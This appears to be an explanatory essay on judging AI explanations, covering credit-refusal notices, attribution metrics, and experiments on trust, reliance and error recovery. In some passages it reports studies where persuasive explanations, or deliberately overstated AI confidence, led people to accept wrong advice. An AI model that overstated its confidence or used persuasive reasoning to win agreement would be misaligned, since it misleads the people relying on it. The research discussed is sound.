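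Ranking factors by their individual effects would not always work either. Shanklin and colleagues show this with the opposite case, in which a penalty applies if either of two things is wrong. Suppose a model adds 4 to the log-odds of anyone with a bankruptcy or an unpaid court judgment, and an applicant has both. Fixing only one leaves the whole penalty in place, so each has an individual effect of zero. A notice based on individual effects would leave both out and might list a trivial factor worth 0.5 instead. The Wells Fargo method would correctly give each of them 2.

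Shanklin and colleagues don't offer a rule that handles both cases. They conclude that a lender who uses the largest shares has to explain why dividing responsibility should take priority over directing applicants to the problems that matter most. So even in their case study, the purpose of the explanation narrows the choice of metric but doesn't settle it.

### One refusal, three readers

The applicant with four problems needs a short list of things to check or change. Credit utilisation should be near the top because she may be able to pay off a credit card within weeks. Other people might also want an explanation of why she was refused credit.

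The lender's developer needs to know that credit history and utilisation matter only in combination. This interaction might reflect a real risk, or the model might have learned it from a handful of unusual borrowers. Shares of 2 and 2 don't reveal the interaction, because they would be the same if each factor had added 2 independently. A useful explanation for the developer would include the effect of every pair of factors, which would be too much detail for a letter to a customer.

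A regulator has to look at more than individual letters. Suppose the model also adds 1 to the log-odds of every woman, which is illegal. This applicant's shares are now 3, 2.5, 2, 2 and 1, so a notice with the top four reasons leaves out her sex. If most women the bank refused had at least four larger shares, few letters would mention sex, although each would correctly report the largest shares. A regulator who had the attributions for all the bank's applicants would easily find the discrimination, because sex would add the same amount for every woman and nothing for any man.

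An explanation that meets one reader's needs can fail another's. This most weakens the notices as a deterrent, because they deter lenders only if lenders expect to be found out.

### What people want from an explanation

In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied how people's requirements for an explanation change with its use. They surveyed 35 experts on explainable AI, who each considered one of five applications, such as evaluating loan applications or diagnosing patients. The experts rated the importance of 12 qualities for several uses of an explanation, on a scale from 1 to 5. Another 32 people recruited online did the same for an AI system that advises on personal investments.

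The experts' average ratings for three of the uses show how much the priorities differ.

| Quality | Improving the model | Supporting a decision | Auditing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.61 | 4.14 | 4.54 |
| Stability | 4.27 | 3.83 | 3.83 |
| Completeness | 3.67 | 3.11 | 4.37 |
| Interactivity | 3.33 | 4.29 | 3.89 |
| Actionability | 3.48 | 3.91 | 3.06 |

Completeness, or covering everything the model uses, ranks third among the 12 qualities for auditing and last for supporting a decision. Interactivity, the ability to answer follow-up questions, ranks first for supporting a decision but ninth for improving the model. The type of application made no detectable difference, so a loan officer and a doctor who use an explanation for the same purpose may want much the same from it.

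Faithfulness was important for every use, but people were willing to accept less of it when they only wanted a quick idea of what a system can do. They also gave high ratings throughout to *translucence*, or openness about an explanation's limitations. Liao and colleagues note that few existing methods offer this.

These are opinions from a small sample, and Liao and colleagues warn against relying on the exact numbers. More importantly for credit notices, none of the six uses in the survey was by someone the system had turned down. The "decision" in the table is the loan officer's. The experts ranked actionability in the middle or lower for all three of these uses, but a refused applicant might well rank it first.

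### A different score for each use

Liao and colleagues suggest using the ratings as weights, so that an explanation method gets a separate weighted score for each use, rather than applying one set of weights to everyone. Suppose one method scores 0.9 for completeness and 0.3 for actionability, and another scores 0.3 and 0.9. Weighted by the experts' ratings, the first method scores higher for auditing (0.65 to 0.55), and the second scores higher for supporting a decision (0.63 to 0.57).

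A weighted sum still lets good qualities make up for bad ones, and the experts' ratings are too close together to prevent this. If all 12 of their ratings for auditing were used directly as weights, faithfulness would get 4.54 out of 42.55, or about 11 per cent. An explanation with no faithfulness and perfect marks for everything else would then score 89 out of 100. Liao and colleagues only propose that the ratings should inform the weights, so a user could make faithfulness count for more. But Regulation B handles this better by making accuracy a condition, so a lender can't compensate for a false reason by expressing it clearly.

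### How much a fixed purpose settles

Defenders of faithfulness scores can accept that readers have different needs and still argue that a score is valid once someone has specified its purpose and audience. Shanklin and colleagues partly agree. They think a metric can provide a definite assessment of an explanation once the open choices have been made and justified.

This reply works well for a narrow enough purpose, such as helping applicants find mistakes in their records. A lender could take applications that its model approves, insert a single error that makes the model refuse each one, and measure the percentage of notices that list the entry with the error. That percentage would be easy to interpret. The test would also help settle how to treat interactions. Because correcting the error always reverses the refusal, a method should score lower if it splits that entry's effect with another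 factor and then leaves the entry out of the notice.

An applicant's record might list somebody else's unpaid debt as both a late payment and a court judgment. If the model applies the same penalty whether one or both entries appear, correcting only one would change nothing. The test would have to include pairs of errors to cover such cases.

The score's validity also doesn't extend to other purposes. Lenders have to send one notice that both helps applicants and deters discrimination, and a high score for helping applicants doesn't show that the notice deters discrimination. The score doesn't rate the model either. The bank that adds 1 to every woman's log-odds could get a perfect score on the test for mistakes, because its letters could identify every incorrect entry without mentioning sex.

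## Experiments on explanations, trust and the quality of decisions

A bank that picks a metric to suit its loan officers still has to find out whether the explanations help them make better loans. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) points out that studies of explanations for decision-makers still tend to measure trust and reliance, and rarely measure the quality of the decisions.

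### Trust, agreement and appropriate reliance

*Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) notes that some researchers treat trust as an attitude and others as behaviour. Questionnaires measure the attitude, or *stated trust*. The behavioural measure is *agreement*, the share of decisions in which people follow the system's advice. Both can rise whether or not the advice is good. Appropriate reliance depends on whether the advice is right, so researchers need to measure both how often people accept right advice and how often they reject wrong advice.

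Suppose a loan officer handles 100 applications, each with the system's advice to approve or refuse. Without explanations she accepts 70 per cent of the advice, and with them 90 per cent. In both cases she accepts wrong advice as readily as right advice. There are only two options, so when she rejects the advice, she is right exactly when it was wrong. These are her correct decisions:

| Acceptance | System right in 80 cases | System right in 40 cases |
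|---|---|---|
| 70% | 56 + 6 = 62 | 28 + 18 = 46 |
| 90% | 72 + 2 = 74 | 36 + 6 = 42 |

The first number in each sum comes from accepting right advice and the second from rejecting wrong advice. The explanations add 20 acceptances in both columns, so her trust, measured by acceptance, grows by the same amount. With the better system, 16 of these acceptances turn a wrong decision into a right one and 4 do the reverse, so her decisions improve overall. With the worse system, 8 help and 12 hurt, so her decisions get worse.

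Accepting more of the advice, right and wrong alike, therefore leads to more correct decisions whenever the system is right more than half the time, whatever the explanations contain. An expensive-looking screen could have the same effect. A useful explanation would change which advice she accepts. If she accepted 90 per cent of the right advice but only half of the wrong advice, she would agree with the better system 82 times instead of 90, and make 82 correct decisions instead of 74.

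An experiment on medical diagnosis comes close to this example. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, analysed 3,855 diagnoses by 257 medical students who had advice from an AI system. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right, which was 73 per cent of the time, and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. These figures imply an average gain of about 3.3 points. If both effects stayed the same size, explanations would lower average accuracy with an AI that was right less than about 44 per cent of the time.

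Khanna and colleagues attribute the pattern to explanations that are equally persuasive whether the advice is good or bad. The students treated the explained AI as 15.2 points more accurate than it was. The effect also varied between students. Overconfident novices gained 9.9 points overall, while competent students with a suitable degree of doubt lost 12.4 points when the AI was wrong. A hospital that looked only at the average effect could introduce explanations that mislead its best diagnosticians.

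### More confidence without more accuracy

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with university students, who earned money for each correct answer. Two used RAVEN matrices, visual puzzles in which the solver chooses the missing panel of a pattern from eight options. The third used logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test.

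In the first experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing an explanation of it. The explanation was either a written rationale from the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap for DCNet, a network trained on these puzzles.

| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
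| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

People became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy further. The explanation also did not help them notice the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, they were right 33.7 per cent of the time both before and after the explanation.

The rise in confidence is statistically significant but small, at 0.2 points, and the explanations may not have caused it. Everyone saw an explanation at the third stage, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reading one from the effect of considering the same puzzle for a third time.

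### Recovering from the AI's mistakes

In the second experiment, Cohen and colleagues compared different kinds of support by dividing 100 people into five equal groups. One group worked alone. The other four saw the AI's answer, either by itself or with a written explanation, a heatmap, or a list of the probabilities the AI gave to each of the eight options. Each person attempted ten puzzles, which the researchers had chosen so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four.

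People working alone got 24.6 per cent right, and the four groups with AI support got between 53.5 and 60.5 per cent. The differences among the four groups were too small to rule out chance. The best-known result is about *error recovery*, the share of the AI's wrong answers that people replaced with the correct one.

| Support | Agreement when AI was right | Error recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
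| Written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |

(The 57.0 per cent is calculated from the two rates beside it.) Each group of 20 people saw 80 wrong answers in total. The group given written explanations corrected 13 of them, and the group given probabilities corrected 30.

The researchers have changed their interpretation of these figures. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), the first version of the paper was titled *The Persuasion Paradox* and stated that fluent explanations systematically increase people's confidence in AI and reliance on it. The August 2026 revision has a more neutral title and reports that the differences in error recovery across the four kinds of support are not statistically significant (*p* = .055). If the kind of support made no difference, chance alone would produce differences at least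 this large about 5.5 per cent of the time, just above the conventional limit of 5 per cent.

That result narrowly misses significance, and with so few people per group it is little evidence that the formats work equally well. The design is a bigger problem. The written explanations came from Claude and the probabilities from DCNet, and the researchers chose the puzzles separately for each group because they needed six right and four wrong answers from each model. If DCNet's mistakes fell on puzzles that people find easier, the probability group would have corrected more of them regardless of the format.

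A list of probabilities also gives more information than a single confidence figure, because someone who doubts the AI's first choice can see its second, which may be correct. Some of the 30 corrections could have come from this hint rather than from better judgement about when to doubt the AI.

### The opposite result on the LSAT

The written explanations did best in the third experiment, in which 80 people answered LSAT questions. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, the written explanations and the probabilities, and was again right on six questions out of ten. Another group saw explanations by human experts.

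| Support | Accuracy | Error recovery | Stated trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 27.5% | Not reported |
| AI's written explanation | 72.5% | 47.5% | 4.45 |
| Expert explanation | 55.5% | 36.2% | 3.80 |
| Probabilities | 47.0% | 35.0% | 4.00 |

Only the group given the AI's written explanations was more accurate than the AI itself, which scored 60 per cent. The group's advantage in accuracy is large and statistically significant. The evidence on recovery is less certain, because the paper reports the same test result for recovery as for accuracy, and one is probably a copying mistake. Even this group corrected no more than half of the AI's errors.

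Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit the LSAT because its questions are verbal, whereas someone solving a visual puzzle has to translate the description back into shapes. The probabilities were also less informative on the LSAT, since ChatGPT-5 often gave very high ones to wrong answers. For the puzzles, the researchers asked Claude to justify its best choice, but for the LSAT they asked ChatGPT-5 to comment on every option, so a reader could compare the case for a wrong answer with the case for the right one. Because the experiments differed in so many ways, nobody can tell which difference reversed the result.

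Stated trust was a reasonably good guide to performance here. On the puzzles, people trusted the probabilities most, with an average of 4.54, and were most accurate with them. On the LSAT, the same was true of the AI's explanations. But the differences in trust were not statistically significant in either experiment, and on the LSAT people trusted the probabilities slightly more than the expert explanations, although they did worse with the probabilities.

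### What a confidence figure adds

The comparison with probabilities matters because a confidence figure is much easier to produce than an explanation. The expert explanations in the LSAT experiment came from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), which found that people and AI together did better than either alone on every task it tested. However, explanations brought no apparent benefit over showing only the AI's confidence.

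The same paper makes a good objection to earlier experiments in which explanations improved decisions. The AI in those experiments was more accurate than the people, so anything that made people follow its advice more often would have raised their score, and letting the AI decide alone would have produced a higher score still. In the loan example, an officer who accepts 90 per cent of the better system's advice gets 74 decisions right, but she would get 80 right by accepting all of it.

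A confidence figure should help people accept right advice and reject wrong advice if it is *calibrated*, meaning that advice given with 80 per cent confidence is right about 80 per cent of the time. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people who saw confidence levels followed the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong, while explanations barely changed how much people relied on it. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* found that miscalibrated confidence scores improved accuracy by only about 2 per cent, because people accepted wrong recommendations with high confidence scores and rejected correct ones with low scores.

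Confidence figures that match an AI's actual accuracy don't always produce the best decisions, though. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* used data from thousands of interactions to predict how people respond to advice, and adjusted the AI's stated confidence to improve their final answers. Overstating the confidence helped in experiments on four tasks with hundreds of participants, probably because people often give good advice too little weight, which exaggeration offsets. But the same exaggeration would do harm if the model were poor, as in the loan example, and people who discovered it might discount the figures in future.

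### Empty explanations in a chess experiment

If any explanation pleases people, satisfaction ratings can't separate good explanations from bad ones. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, tested this with chess puzzles. Online workers practised on up to ten puzzles, getting a recommendation of the best move after a mistake, and then tried up to five more without help. One group got only the recommendations. Another also got *placebic* explanations, which sound like reasons but add no information, such as "This move is the most advantageous." A third got the recommendations with useful explanations, for example that the move attacks the king and the rook at once.

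The score for a puzzle was 1/√(moves × seconds), so solving one in the minimum two moves and 30 seconds would give 0.129.

| Explanation | Practice score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Placebic | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Useful | 0.126 | 0.129 |

On the test, the group with useful explanations did significantly better than the group with placebic ones, but not significantly better than the group with no explanations. Shymanski and colleagues discarded 44 per cent of the test attempts as unfinished, too slow or full of mistakes. They discarded nearly the same share from each group, so the exclusions probably didn't favour any of them.

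The questionnaires showed no significant differences. People were about equally satisfied with no explanations, empty ones and useful ones, and did not rate the useful ones as better at explaining. This supports part of the paper's argument, because a researcher who had relied on the questionnaires would have missed the difference in test scores. But it contradicts the abstract's claim that most explanations increase satisfaction whatever their quality, since neither kind did in this experiment. Shymanski and colleagues suspect that the explanations annoyed people, because the rest of the screen blurred each time one appeared.

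Shymanski and colleagues cite a small 2019 experiment by Eiband and others in which empty, or "placebic", explanations raised perceived trust in an app that recommended meals about as much as real ones did.

People do mind an explanation that they can see is wrong. *What did my car say?* (2025) put 232 people in a simulated ride in a self-driving car that explained its actions. Errors in the explanations lowered their satisfaction and their opinion of the car's driving, even though the driving was identical. Passengers could presumably compare the explanations with the road ahead. "This move is the most advantageous" is uninformative but not false, so a chess player has no error to object to.

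### Trust in an unfavourable court ruling

UCD Smurfit School's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* summarises an experiment in which explanations clearly raised trust. Researchers from the school and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine losing a case in which the court had used AI. Some read how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation.

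On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one, and emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who read how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation. The researchers think explanations work mainly by making people feel that the court respects them.

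That is a real benefit, since people who lose a case have a legitimate interest in respectful treatment. But the ruling was imaginary and had no correct outcome, so the experiment could not show whether the extra trust was deserved or whether the people who decided against appealing were right to do so. Appeals exist partly to correct wrong decisions. Suppose a court wrongly rules against 20 people out of 100, and explanations cut the share who appeal from 50 to 35 per cent, whether or not the ruling was wrong. The court would receive 12 fewer unfounded appeals, but three more wrong rulings would stand. Similarly, a credit applicant who accepts a clear explanation of a mistaken refusal leaves the mistake uncorrected.

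### When people prefer the less useful help

Other experiments have measured both attitudes and decisions and found that the two don't always match. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca et al., 2020) found that people's trust in a system and preference for it did not predict how well they made decisions with it. Results from a common substitute for real decisions, in which people predict the AI's output from its explanations, did not predict this either.

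In a 2021 follow-up, *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that make people think before they accept an AI's advice, such as asking them to make their own decision first. These designs reduced over-reliance on wrong advice compared with ordinary explanations. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. A company that chose its design by user ratings would have rejected the ones that best protected people from the AI's mistakes.

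Reducing over-reliance is not enough, because it can also make people reject good advice. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three ways of modifying a language model's advice, with 400 people answering LSAT questions and estimating quantities from images. The changes reduced over-reliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance. In some settings, people also became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the advice. In the loan example, this is like the officer accepting 70 per cent of both good and bad advice instead of 90 per cent. The officer would catch four more of the better system's mistakes but reject 16 more pieces of good advice.

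### Explanations that people can check

The most promising account is that explanations help when they make the AI's advice easier to check. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations rarely help a person and an AI do better together than either would alone, because few explanations let the person verify the AI's answer.

Experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in 2023 support this. As SmarterArticles describes them, 731 people in five studies solved mazes with a simulated AI. The researchers argued that people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against what they stand to gain. How much people over-relied on the AI depended on the difficulty of the task and of the explanation, and on the money at stake. A route drawn through a maze is much quicker to check than to find, so it is worth checking. If checking an explanation takes as long as solving the maze,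 people have little reason to read it.

The LSAT result fits this account, because a reader can compare a claim about an argument with the argument on the page. Checking may be harder when people assess competition entries, because the page has no answer about whether a project is promising to compare the explanation with. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports on an experiment in which people screened real submissions to a social-impact competition run through MIT Solve. A language model's recommendations improved their decisions when given without reasons. Adding a written explanation made people follow the recommendations more, and challenge the wrong ones less, without improving the decisions.

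Loan decisions are somewhere in between. If the bank's system recommends refusing a loan because debt payments take 48 per cent of the applicant's income, the loan officer can check that figure against the applicant's bank statements, but not whether it should lower the applicant's score by 18 points. The explanation should therefore help the officer catch errors in the data but not errors in the model's scoring, and an experiment that tested only one type of error would be misleading about the other.

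A correct explanation can also make a wrong answer more believable. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) studied people who examined chest X-rays with advice from an AI, and varied whether the advice and the explanation were correct. Explanations helped when both were correct or both were wrong, and did harm when only one was correct. When the advice was wrong, a correct explanation misled people into agreeing with it. A score that rewards correct explanations would go up in that case while the diagnoses got worse.

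### A trust coefficient based on behaviour

Someone who wants a single number for trust could take it from people's decisions instead of a questionnaire. Schmidt and Biessmann proposed one in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Their *trust coefficient* compares how closely people follow the model with how closely they follow the truth:

*T* = *I*(decisions, predictions) / *I*(decisions, correct answers).

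*I* is *mutual information*, which measures how much you learn about one thing by knowing another. (Schmidt and Biessmann measure information per unit of time, but the time cancels out when both parts of the ratio come from the same decisions.) A coefficient above 1 is a warning that people follow the model more closely than they follow the truth.

Unlike stated trust and agreement, this measure uses the correct answers, so it can detect people who copy a model's mistakes. But it does not show whether their decisions are getting better.

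In the loan example, assume that half of the applications deserve approval and that the errors fall evenly on both kinds. With the system that is right in 80 cases, raising acceptance of its advice from 70 to 90 per cent moves the coefficient from 2.8 to 3.1. With the system that is right in 40, it moves from about 26 to 29. The coefficient rises by roughly a tenth both times, although the decisions improve with the first system and get worse with the second. This is partly because mutual information ignores whether decisions tend to be right or wrong. In a yes-or-no task, someone who is right 42 per cent of the time reveals as much about the correct answers as someone who is right 58 per cent of the time, because an observer could reverse the decisions.

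A coefficient of 1 can also be misleading. Under the same assumptions, the coefficient is 1 whenever the officer accepts half of the wrong advice, however much of the right advice she accepts. If she accepts 90 per cent of the better system's right advice, she makes 82 correct decisions, but if she accepts only 60 per cent, she makes 58. The coefficient is 1 in both cases, so it does not reflect the 24 additional mistakes she makes by rejecting more of the right advice.

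Reporting the two rates separately, as Cohen and colleagues do, avoids these problems and lets readers calculate how accurate people would be with a different AI. In the puzzle experiment, the group with probabilities was more accurate than the group with written explanations when the AI was right 60 per cent of the time. If people kept the same rates of agreement and recovery, the group with written explanations would be more accurate with any AI that was right more than about 72 per cent of the time.
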